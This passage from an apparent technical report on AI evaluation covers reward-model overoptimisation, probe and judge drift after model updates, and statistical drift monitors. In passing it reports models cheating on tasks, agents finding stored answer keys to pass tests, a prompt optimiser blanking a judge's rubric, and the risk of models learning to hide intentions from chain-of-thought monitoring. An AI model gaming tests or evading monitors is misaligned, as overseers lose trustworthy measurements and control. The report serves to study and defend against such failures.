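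The evaluation shows that a calibration from an audit in which no model cheated would be useless here, because a pass no longer reliably means the model solved the task. It can't show that training caused the cheating. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat.

### Fresh labels in each round

The most direct remedy is to stop periodically, have experts label the new system's outputs, and refit the proxy before training continues. Gao and colleagues estimate from their curve that dividing the same total distance into k rounds adds β·d·log k to the final true reward. Going from one round to four adds 1.39βd, and it takes 16 rounds to add that much again. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Extra rounds don't reduce the part of the problem that comes from selecting on random error.

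*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a simulated gold model. Overoptimisation did less harm with each round, but improvements began to level off after three. Restarting from the original model in every round was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the model could improve.

Some of the old labels may be reusable. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model fitted to the starting model's outputs becomes inaccurate for the trained model's outputs, even with unlimited data from the starting model. Its method periodically refits the reward model, giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new outputs. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

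Refitting also matters for activation probes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against fixed probes improved the probes' scores but left the unwanted behaviour in place. Training against probes that the researchers kept updating reduced harmful answers and dishonesty, and newly fitted probes could still detect both afterwards. The results cover only two kinds of behaviour in models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't establish that training against probes is safe in general.

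Four rounds of 200 audits would take 200 hours of expert time, and some of the labels must be held out of the refitting to test the new proxy.

### Proxies kept out of training

A developer can train on one proxy and keep another for checking. Yang and colleagues checked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much as the training judge but only had to grade test answers every 20 steps. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) does the same for code, training models on an evaluator with known leaks and using a strict evaluator only for auditing.

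The withheld proxy can also be based on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR credits OpenAI with not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR therefore found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. It would worry more if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection.

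A withheld judge can still overrate answers if it shares errors with the training judge. In the best-of-16 example, if a second judge's errors had the same variance as the first judge's and a correlation of 0.4 with them, the second judge would overrate the kept answers by 5 points on average, compared with 12.5 for the first.

A withheld proxy also becomes a target when it is used to choose between versions. Suppose a developer saves 30 equally good versions during training, and each version's withheld score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points. The version with the highest withheld score will look about 3 points better than it is. A final audit should therefore use cases that weren't used to choose the version.

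*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes similar problems without retraining, when a language model rewrites another model's prompts to raise that model's score. In one case, agents found stored answer keys and passed 100% of the tests, although their true pass rate was 68%. In another, the model rewriting the prompts replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's output, so it filled in a default rating of 3, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

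Wahi's remedies include test cases withheld from the optimiser and "canary" cases that no system can pass legitimately, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. The source is a single-author field report based on small test suites, and a model produced most of the reference ratings in its rubric example.

### Several proxies

Averaging several judges' scores reduces the error that selection can exploit, but only to the extent that the judges' errors differ. In the best-of-16 example, averaging nine judges with independent errors would cut the overrating of the kept answer from 12.5 points to 1.9. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, it would fall only to 6.8. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites earlier studies in which combining reward models reduced the harm but, according to the title of one of them, did not eliminate reward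 hacking.

Yang and colleagues tried a version that needs fewer resources, in which they ignored a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for the model to rely on a trick that satisfies one criterion. Late in training, the withheld judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model was up to 2 points higher on medical questions and 7 points higher on science questions than without the change. The science scores still fell 16 to 18 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 points in the ordinary run.

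### Stopping early

Stopping at the right time would have helped more than dropout in those runs. On science questions, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5%, while the better of the two dropout settings averaged 57.4% late in training. But nobody could have used the training score to decide when to stop, because in all four of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues it was highest at or near the end, even when the panel's score had already begun to fall.

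Developers who can't afford a withheld panel may be able to use a signal from the model itself. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In each run, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The signal looks promising, but each setup had only one training run, and the signal can't reveal faults that the rubric ignores.

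Another option is to limit how far training moves the system from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that a KL divergence penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Aouad and colleagues studied how the limit should depend on the number of labels. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

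σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms in the braces is smaller limits the gain. Once K passes the second term, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of labels justifies an increase of only about 0.7 in K.

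In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the best gain grew with the number of labels roughly as the formula predicts. These tests only involved selecting or reweighting answers that a fixed model had already written. Reinforcement learning can produce answers unlike any in the labelled data, so a limit that works for selection may be too loose for training.

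## Activation probes after a model update

An LLM judge can grade any system that writes text, but an activation probe takes its input from the internal activations of one particular model. An ordinary update changes those activations, so it can make the probe less accurate even if nobody has trained the model against it.

### How a linear probe works

To build a linear probe, the simplest kind, an evaluator runs a few hundred or a few thousand labelled prompts through a model and records the activations at one layer. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the activations are typically 3,500 to 5,000 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The evaluator averages them over the prompt's tokens, or keeps only the last token's, so each prompt becomes one list of numbers, x.

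Logistic regression then finds the weights w and offset b that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probe's score is w·x + b, so it multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results, and adds the offset. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along it a prompt lies. The evaluator then picks a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of harmless prompts reach.

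Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The chosen probe, a small neural network, had a weighted error of 2.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, had a weighted error of 2.0% but cost more than ten thousand times as much. The researchers set the probe's threshold on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

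A probe's weights are specific to the model it was trained on, because the 500th activation in one model has no particular relation to the 500th in another. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same number of layers and activations of the same length, and the probes did no better than chance. An updated model is usually much closer to its predecessor than Llama is to Mistral, so an old probe has a better chance of working on it.

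### Losing the ranking or only the threshold

After an update, a probe may no longer rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Even if it ranks them as well as before, the old threshold may flag a different share of each.

The usual measure of ranking is AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. The threshold determines the detection rate (sensitivity), which is the share of harmful prompts flagged, and the false positive rate (one minus specificity), which is the share of harmless prompts flagged.

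Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 2.5, and each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. An update then moves every score by the same amount, but the threshold stays at 2.33.

| | Before the update | All scores rise by 1 | All scores fall by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% | 9.2% | 0.04% |
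| Detection rate | 57% | 88% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Estimated share of harmful prompts (truly 5%) | 5% | 22% | 0.1% |

The last row is a Rogan-Gladen estimate that uses the error rates from before the update. It is badly wrong in both directions, even though the update did not change the order of the prompts. Moving the threshold by 1, as the scores moved, would correct the estimate.

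Now suppose the average score falls only for harmful prompts, from 2.5 to 1.5. The detection rate again drops to 20%, but the false positive rate stays at 1% and AUC falls to 0.86. No threshold can restore the old performance. An evaluator who checked the probe only on harmless prompts wouldn't notice the change.

### Ranking after quantisation and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested whether frozen probes keep their ranking on nine updated versions of Gemma 2 2B and 12 of Qwen2.5 7B. Some updates were quantisations, which store a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

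Four kinds of probe detected harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, and the difference between unsafe requests and ones that only sound unsafe. The last kind used XSTest, a public test set with questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The labels came from datasets or from the templates that generated the prompts, not from expert audits.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
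|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate or merged into the model | 1,440 | −0.04 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.06 | 54% | 14% |

These 2,520 tests contain much less information than 2,520 independent tests would, because each probe appears at six layers and with five overlapping training samples, and there were only four distinct fine-tunes of each model. Still, the difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is far too large to dismiss, and it appeared in both models.

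The drop in AUC depended about as much on the task as on the update. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the tests on personal information, 36% on harmfulness, 21% on high stakes and 8% on XSTest. One of the fine-tunes taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may explain part of the 57%. But fine-tuning the models on refusals left the XSTest probes comparatively stable, so changing a behaviour doesn't necessarily degrade the probe for it.

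AUC can also make a loss look small. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUC was 0.014, but the median fall in the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 12 percentage points.

In most cases the updated model still contained the information, but the old probe's weights no longer matched it. In 42 tests, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

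Duan could partly predict which probes would degrade before testing them on the updated model. The predictor used information such as the type of update, the layer and how well the probe originally separated the classes. For new types of update, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in AUC, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For new models, its advantage over the table was only 0.03.

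The predictor needs no labels for the new update, but it has to learn from earlier updates tested with labels. It is therefore best used to decide which probes to check first. Duan found that checking the riskiest 30% of probes identified as much as 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler ways of choosing.

### Thresholds after public model releases

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how many harmless prompts the old threshold flagged after an update, which Duan didn't do. They studied 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, testing two of the updates on two datasets and the rest on one, for 18 tests in total. They trained each probe on 3,200 prompts with labels from public safety datasets, at whichever layer ranked best. Before the update, each probe's threshold flagged 1% of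 harmless prompts.

The table shows five of the tests. The change in the false positive rate is an average over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.

| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Detection rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base model to first fine-tune | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
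| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Tülu 3 8B, first to second training stage | 0.8 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so none of these probes was stale by Duan's criteria. Four of the ten increases were close to twofold and could have been above or below it with a different split. The largest increase, from 1.0% to 15.1% of harmless prompts flagged, was clearly too big for a different split to bring it below twofold.

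Eight of the ten increases came from the nine tests in the study's first phase, which mostly compared base models with the chat models made from them. The first phase also used raw prompts, while the second mostly used the chat format and relied on different data, so it is unclear from this study whether the increases came from turning base models into chat models, the prompt format or the data.

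A looser threshold helped somewhat. With a 5% target, the rate at least doubled in five tests and fell by more than half in one.

A real update can change the spread of the scores as well as shift them. If harmless scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a threshold T flags a share 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ) of them, where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. In the invented example, the threshold flags 9.2% of harmless scores if the mean rises by 1, and 13.5% if the standard deviation also grows by 20%.

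In the second phase, Shire and Kim looked at 22 combinations of update and layer where the false positive rate had clearly changed. Changes in mean and spread together explained the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 17 of them, while the change in mean alone did so in nine.

This suggests a check that needs no new labels. After an update, an evaluator runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and estimates the false positive rate from the mean and spread of their scores. Over 156 combinations of update and layer in the first phase, the check caught 92% of cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUC caught 2%. Counting how many stored prompts now reach the threshold caught 94% and cleared 89%, about as good as the formula, so there is little reason to use the formula instead.

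The stored prompts have to resemble the ones that matter. When Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, the false positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts more than twice as often after the update as before.

The data used for fine-tuning may matter more than the number of training steps. Shire and Kim trained Mistral 7B for 25, 100 or 400 steps on general instructions or on safety data. After 25 steps on one safety dataset, the false positive rate was typically off by a factor of about ten, compared with 1.6 for general instructions. After 100 steps, the factors were about 4.6 and 1.4. They ran each fine-tune only once, so the exact figures could easily change, but skipping the check just because an update was small would be unwise.

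### Repairs and the labels they need

None of the main repairs in these studies took any new labels.

| Repair | What the evaluator needs after the update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | New scores for 1,000 stored harmless prompts | False positive rate within about 2% of its target |
| Realign the activations | Unlabelled prompts run through both versions | Ranking restored, but often not the false positive rate |
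| Retrain the probe | Labelled prompts run through the new version | A median of 98% of the lost AUC recovered |

The easiest repair is to reset the threshold. With a 1% target, the evaluator scores the stored harmless prompts on the new model and moves the threshold to the score that 1% of them reach. In all nine tests of the first phase, this returned the false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold can't restore detection ability lost in the update. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, the detection rate after the repair was 35% on one dataset, down from 40% originally, and 63% on the other, down from 71%. In the remaining tests, the detection rate stayed close to its old level or rose.

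Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study, then under review, in which re-setting a threshold on harmless prompts restored the false positive rate only if those prompts came from the same population as the ones originally used to validate the threshold.

Duan's realignment keeps the original probe and threshold and converts the new model's activations to match the old model's. An evaluator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions, fits a linear map A from the new activations to the old ones, and scores each new prompt as w·(Ax) + b. Of 216 tests, 111 involved a stale probe, and realignment repaired all 111.

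A repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, and most results were much better. For personal information, the best realigned probes reached an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

But Duan judged the repair by ranking. When Shire and Kim tried two versions of it, AUC, which measures ranking, stayed high while the false positive rate often missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5. In the first phase, this happened in all nine tests with one version and in six with the other. An evaluator who realigns the activations should therefore still set the threshold again.

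These repairs take so little work mainly because the labels belong to the prompts. A question about killing a Python process is harmless whichever version of the model receives it, so its label stays valid after the update. A probe that predicts whether an expert would pass the model's *answer* needs new labels, because the updated model writes new answers and someone has to judge them before an evaluator can set a threshold. Probes on answers may also degrade faster. In a small comparison of 12 tests, Duan found an AUC loss of 0.08 for probes on answers and 0.03 for probes on prompts.

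### Probes that carry over

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, reports more encouraging results for reusing probes. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest for four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on text from its stronger reasoning model, R1. The change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

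This happened even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. If the safe and unsafe prompts form equal round clouds, a probe keeps a share cos θ of the distance between them after a rotation by θ, which is 87% for 30°. In the invented example, that would lower AUC only from 0.96 to 0.94. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe found. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's score. The size of the angle didn't predict the change in AUC, so measuring it is a poor substitute for testing the probe.

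Bakker and Louizos wanted probes trained on one model to work on an entirely different one. They describe each prompt by how similar its activations are to those of 300 to 600 fixed reference prompts. For activations u and v, the measure is the angle arccos(u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖)), computed over all layers together. A prompt can be close to reference prompt 12 and far from reference prompt 40 in both models, even if their activations have different values. A probe trained on these angles can run on a new model as soon as that model has processed the reference prompts, which need no labels.

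On one set of safety prompts, these probes had an average AUC of 0.95 on the model they were trained on and 0.86 on other models. The labels came from Llama Guard, another language model. For predicting whether a model would solve a maths problem, the figures were 0.82 and 0.78. An ordinary probe trained directly on the new model also achieved 0.78.

The failures are harder to foresee. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred maths probe scored 0.52, barely above chance, although a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. Detecting this failure requires labelled results from the new model. Bakker and Louizos also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models with LoRA and QLoRA, and found that probes based on angles held up better than ordinary ones. This is encouraging, but they measured ranking, so the result doesn't show that an old threshold would still be right.

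A probe can fail on new kinds of input even if the model stays the same. In experiments by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of the short attack prompts that cybersecurity experts had labelled, and 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. A short harmful request has almost no effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The probe they chose uses the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens, and it missed only 3% of the long attacks. If an update encourages people to send longer prompts, checking the threshold on old, short prompts would not reveal this problem.

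### Why the studies disagree

Tsatsos concludes that probes can be reused, while Shire and Kim warn that the same kind of update breaks them. Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of metric. Both studies tested the step from the Llama 3.1 8B base model to its chat model and found a slightly higher AUC afterwards. Shire and Kim also measured the false positive rate at the old threshold, and it had doubled. Tsatsos's results give similar reason for caution, since the probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

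Duan found much more damage to ranking, with a median fall in AUC of 0.037 under LoRA, compared with 0.009 in Shire and Kim's nine fine-tunes. The metric can't explain the difference, since both results are falls in AUC. The size of the update doesn't seem to explain it either. Turning a base model into a chat model normally takes far more training than a small LoRA fine-tune, yet the public releases barely changed AUC.

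The task explains only part of the difference. Probes for personal information, which the other studies didn't test, accounted for 360 of Duan's 768 large drops, while Duan's XSTest probes mostly still worked, as Tsatsos's did. But according to Shire and Kim, ordinary probes in the study by Bakker and Louizos lost 5 to 10 points of AUC on XSTest after LoRA, averaged over layers.

The choice of layer probably matters too. Duan included six fixed layers, some where the probe worked well and some where it worked badly. Shire and Kim, like Tsatsos, chose layers where the probe worked well. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUC fall by as much as 0.11.

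The studies also took activations from different tokens. Duan used only the prompt's last token, while Shire and Kim averaged over many. When Shire and Kim repeated their second phase with the last position alone, the OLMo 2 fine-tune's small gain in AUC became a loss of 0.048. No false positive rate doubled in the rerun, but two newly fell by at least half. In the original run, one of those two had doubled and the other had barely changed. The rerun also changed the layer and the probe's training settings, so it can't isolate the effect of the position. Shire and Kim don't explain why their results differ from Duan's.

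## Detecting drift and telling a changed system from a changed judge

After an update, experts can audit a few of the new version's answers, and an evaluator can compare their verdicts with the old calibration's predictions. Landesberg and Narayan call this a transport test. The residual for each audited answer is the expert's verdict Y (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) minus the prediction f(S). The average residual over all of the new version's answers equals the true pass rate minus the estimated one. An average of −0.10 means that the old calibration puts the pass rate ten percentage points too high, and an average of zero means that its estimate is still correct.

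In the running example, f predicts a 94% chance of passing for answers the judge passes and 42% for those it fails. The update lowered the true pass rate from 83% to 70%. It also made the mistakes more plausible, so the judge's specificity fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

| Judge's grade | Expert's verdict | Share of new answers | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 63% | +0.06 |
| Pass | Fail | 15% | −0.94 |
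| Fail | Pass | 7% | +0.58 |
| Fail | Fail | 15% | −0.42 |

The residuals average −0.12, because the old calibration gives a pass rate of 82% when the true one is 70%. Their standard deviation is 0.41. An evaluator needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.41²/0.12² ≈ 90 audits, or 22 hours of expert time, for an 80% chance of detecting this bias with an ordinary test at the 5% level.

The calculation treats f as exact, although f was estimated from only 200 audits. Sampling error in those audits gives the old calibration's estimate a standard error of about two points. If nothing had changed, a test that ignored this error would raise an alarm about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Allowing for it raises the number of new audits needed to about 120.

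Landesberg and Narayan tested whether a calibration learned on Llama 3.3 70B carried over to the other four systems in their study, again with GPT-5 in place of human experts. Three systems passed, and the deliberately unhelpful one failed. Its average residual was −0.31, so the calibrated scores overrated it by an average of 31 points on the 100-point scale. It still ranked last, because its corrected score of about 48 was far below the others, which scored around 75. Landesberg and Narayan would therefore report its rank but not its score.

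None of the three systems that passed was a retrained version of the original, and a bias of 31 points is easy to detect. A smaller failure occurred in a separate experiment on programming problems, in which GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, unit tests supplied the true labels, and the average residual was −0.065. In the running example, detecting a bias of that size would take about 250 audits, more than the 50 to 200 labels per system that Landesberg and Narayan recommend.

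### Why passing the test is weak evidence

A small transport test can easily miss a bias that matters. In the running example, an evaluator with 90 audits would miss a five-point bias about three times in four, and would need about 400 audits to detect it 80% of the time.

An interval for the average residual is more useful than a pass or fail result. Suppose 90 audits give an average of −0.03. The new version passes the test, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to +0.05, so scores from the old calibration could still be too high by as much as 0.11 on average.

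To show that the bias is small, an evaluator has to set a tolerable limit beforehand and check that the whole interval lies within it. With a limit of five points, this takes about 400 audits even if the true bias is zero. An evaluator with that many audits has little reason to keep the old calibration, since 400 random audits of the new version would give its pass rate to within three or four points.

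Errors can also cancel in the average. The old calibration might be ten points too low for the new version's short answers and ten points too high for its long ones. The test would then detect nothing, but the estimate would become wrong as soon as users asked for longer answers. Landesberg and Narayan accept that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a calibration to be fully reusable. They suggest splitting the predictions into ten groups and checking the average residual in each, but 90 audits would leave only nine per group.

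### Looking more than once

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the evaluator runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Drift can happen at any time, so evaluators want to keep checking. If they test a fresh batch of audits every month and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Adding each batch to the earlier ones and retesting the total produces fewer false alarms, but ten such tests still produce at least one about 19% of the time, and a false alarm becomes practically certain if the testing continues indefinitely.

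An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate no matter how often the evaluator inspects the data. The evaluator can build such a test by treating the audits as a series of bets.

The evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each audit, bets that the expert will be harsher than f predicts. After the verdict, the evaluator multiplies the money by 1 − λ(Y − f(S)), where λ is the size of the bet. If the old calibration is still right on average, the residuals Y − f(S) average zero and the multiplier averages 1, so no strategy that sets each bet before seeing the verdict can make money on average. The money can grow on average only if experts are harsher than the calibration predicts.

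With λ = 0.8, the first six audits might go like this.

| Audit | Judge's grade | Expert's verdict | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | 0.95 | $0.95 |
| 2 | Pass | Fail | 1.75 | $1.66 |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | 0.95 | $1.58 |
| 4 | Fail | Fail | 1.33 | $2.11 |
| 5 | Fail | Pass | 0.53 | $1.12 |
| 6 | Pass | Fail | 1.75 | $1.97 |

The evaluator raises an alarm if the money ever reaches $20. In a fair game that starts with $1 and never goes below zero, the chance of that is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, a player who stopped at $20 would have more than $1 on average, and the game wouldn't be fair. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below 5%, even if the evaluator checks after every audit for years.

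With the drift in the running example, the money typically grows by about 5% per audit and takes roughly 60 audits to reach $20. This is a favourable case because a λ of 0.8 is close to ideal for this drift. In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the size of the drift and has to choose each bet from earlier results. Watching for drift in both directions also requires two games, each with a higher threshold.

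### Two alarms and an anchor set

A change in the residuals may come from a change in what the system produces (system drift) or in how the judge scores (judge drift). In the preprint *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) combines two sets of bets to tell them apart.

A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every output. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, costs eight times as much per call and scores a random 30% of them. The strong judge stands in for the expert, and the monitor combines its scores with the cheap judge's, as in prediction-powered inference.

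The first set of bets checks for changes in the system. HelpSteer2, one of Li's two datasets, contains chatbot answers that people rated on five qualities, such as correctness. Li divided the answers into six topics. For each of the 30 combinations of quality and topic, the monitor bets that the strong judge's average score has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li allows a 10% chance of a false alarm across all 30 bets, so the alarm goes off when any bet has multiplied its money by 300. The bets are separate because a decline in one topic barely affects the overall average. In Li's tests, a monitor that pooled the topics never detected a mild decline in a single topic.

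The second set of bets tests whether the judge has changed. It needs an anchor set, a fixed collection of cases with fixed human labels. Li uses 200 anchors. After every five new outputs, the strong judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again, and the monitor bets on a change in the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings. There are ten bets, one for each direction of change in each of five qualities, and the alarm goes off when any of them has multiplied its money by 100. Because the anchors are old outputs that never change, only a change in the judge can affect this gap, even if the system gets better or worse.

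A rule then combines the two alarms. If the anchor alarm goes off first, the rule attributes the drift to the judge. If the system alarm goes off first, the evaluator waits for a set number of further outputs. The rule attributes the drift to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off during the wait, and to the system if it does not. The wait is necessary because a judge that becomes stricter also lowers the scores in the system monitor, which may then raise its alarm first.

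Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, with any change starting after the first 300. The second dataset, TL;DR, contains human-rated summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the results for the main set-up, with a wait of 300 outputs for the changed prompt.

| What changed | Verdict counted | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new version of the judge | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
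| A stricter prompt for the judge, with or without a worse system | Judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Only the system | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | Judge (false alarm) | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

The new version of the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was more lenient on most qualities, by at most 0.07. Li's comparison with other methods puts the HelpSteer2 detection rate at 97% instead of 100%, perhaps because it leaves out alarms that came before the change. Detecting such a small shift took a median of about 500 outputs, or 100 anchor scores, and required a large anchor set. With 50 anchors and one score after every 20 outputs, the method detected the change in only 7% of runs.

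The rule never attributed the effect of the new judge version to the system, but that error was very unlikely because the system alarm responds only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them. The stricter prompt is a better test because it lowered most scores, by as much as 0.15 on HelpSteer2. When the rule waited for 50 outputs, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 runs. Waiting for 300 outputs reduced this to ten.

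In half of those 120 runs, the system had become worse too. Li reasonably counts "judge" as the right verdict for these runs because a changed judge makes the system alarm unreliable. But the rule has no verdict for "both", and the system had declined in 53 of the 110 successes on HelpSteer2. An evaluator who reads "judge" as a sign that the system is fine would miss all 53 declines.

Li also shows that ordinary tests can do badly on the same anchor scores. One test, which Li describes as the industry default, repeats a z-test at the 5% level on a rolling window of recent scores whenever a new score arrives. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the HelpSteer2 streams where nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting method. A classical method with a threshold tuned on streams without drift had a false-alarm rate of 8%, but it also detected the new version of the judge in only 8% of runs,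 which is no better than chance.

The full setup costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything. Most of that goes to the system monitor, and the anchors account for 20 percentage points. Cutting back on anchors is a poor way to save money. When Li cut them to 50, scored one after every 20 outputs and used the short wait, the rule wrongly attributed 48 of 60 artificial changes in the judge to the system.

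### What the anchors can't show

Anchors show how the judge grades old answers, so they can't reveal when an unchanged judge misgrades the new system's answers. This happens in the running example. The judge grades the anchors as before, so the anchor alarm doesn't go off. The judge's pass rate on new answers drops by only two points, and Li's system monitor allows a drop of five. Applied to this judge's grades, the monitor would therefore report no drift, although the true pass rate had fallen by 13 points.

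The table compares this case with three others. In the last row, the system is unchanged but the judge has become stricter, and its sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.75.

| What happened | Judge's pass rate on new answers | Judge's grades on the anchors | Average residual in new expert audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | Same | 0 |
| Worse system, same kinds of mistakes | 72% | Same | −0.09 |
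| Worse system, more plausible mistakes | 78% | Same | −0.12 |
| Same system, stricter judge | 67.5% | Fewer passes | +0.07 |

The stricter judge looks like the worst decline if we go by the judge's pass rate, and the anchors reveal the mistake. But among the cases where the judge stays the same, the pass rate moves less when the true decline is harder to see. Only the expert audits of new answers detect the change in the third row.

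Li's method isn't designed for that row, because it assumes that a drop in the strong judge's scores is a real drop in quality as long as the judge hasn't changed. Anchors therefore supplement the transport test, and they are well worth having because a developer could easily re-score them every day.

Li acknowledges other gaps. The anchor bets pool all topics, so they have less power to detect a judge that has changed on only one, such as code. The human labels can also go out of date if the standard changes. For example, physicians might stop recommending a treatment that the anchors count as correct. A judge that followed the new advice would then appear to have drifted, and experts would have to relabel the anchors.

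### Signals that need no new labels

A developer can look for drift first in the users' inputs and the judge's scores, which are already available. In the running example, the judge's pass rate drops from 80% to 78%. With 10,000 answers from each version, that drop is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is clearly not chance, but it doesn't show how far the true pass rate has fallen. If the judge's specificity had fallen a little further, to 0.43, its pass rate would have stayed at 80% while the true rate fell to 70%.

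*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a preprint from September 2026, proves that no method can guarantee a good calibration without labels from the new cases. Suppose every new answer gets the same score, and either 25% or 75% of the answers are right. The unlabelled data look the same either way, so any method has to make the same prediction in both cases, and it will be at least 25 points off in one of them. This is a worst-case argument, like Wang's about evaluation without labels, and changes in scores could still be informative about real systems.

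The paper's experiments are not encouraging, though. The researchers had 13 language model judges state the probability that an answer was correct, on eight kinds of task such as maths problems, coding and summarisation. They fitted corrections to a judge's stated probabilities on one task and applied them to another. In the main analysis, which covered eight judges and 448 of these transfers, the distance between the score distributions on the two tasks did not significantly predict how wrong the corrected probabilities were.

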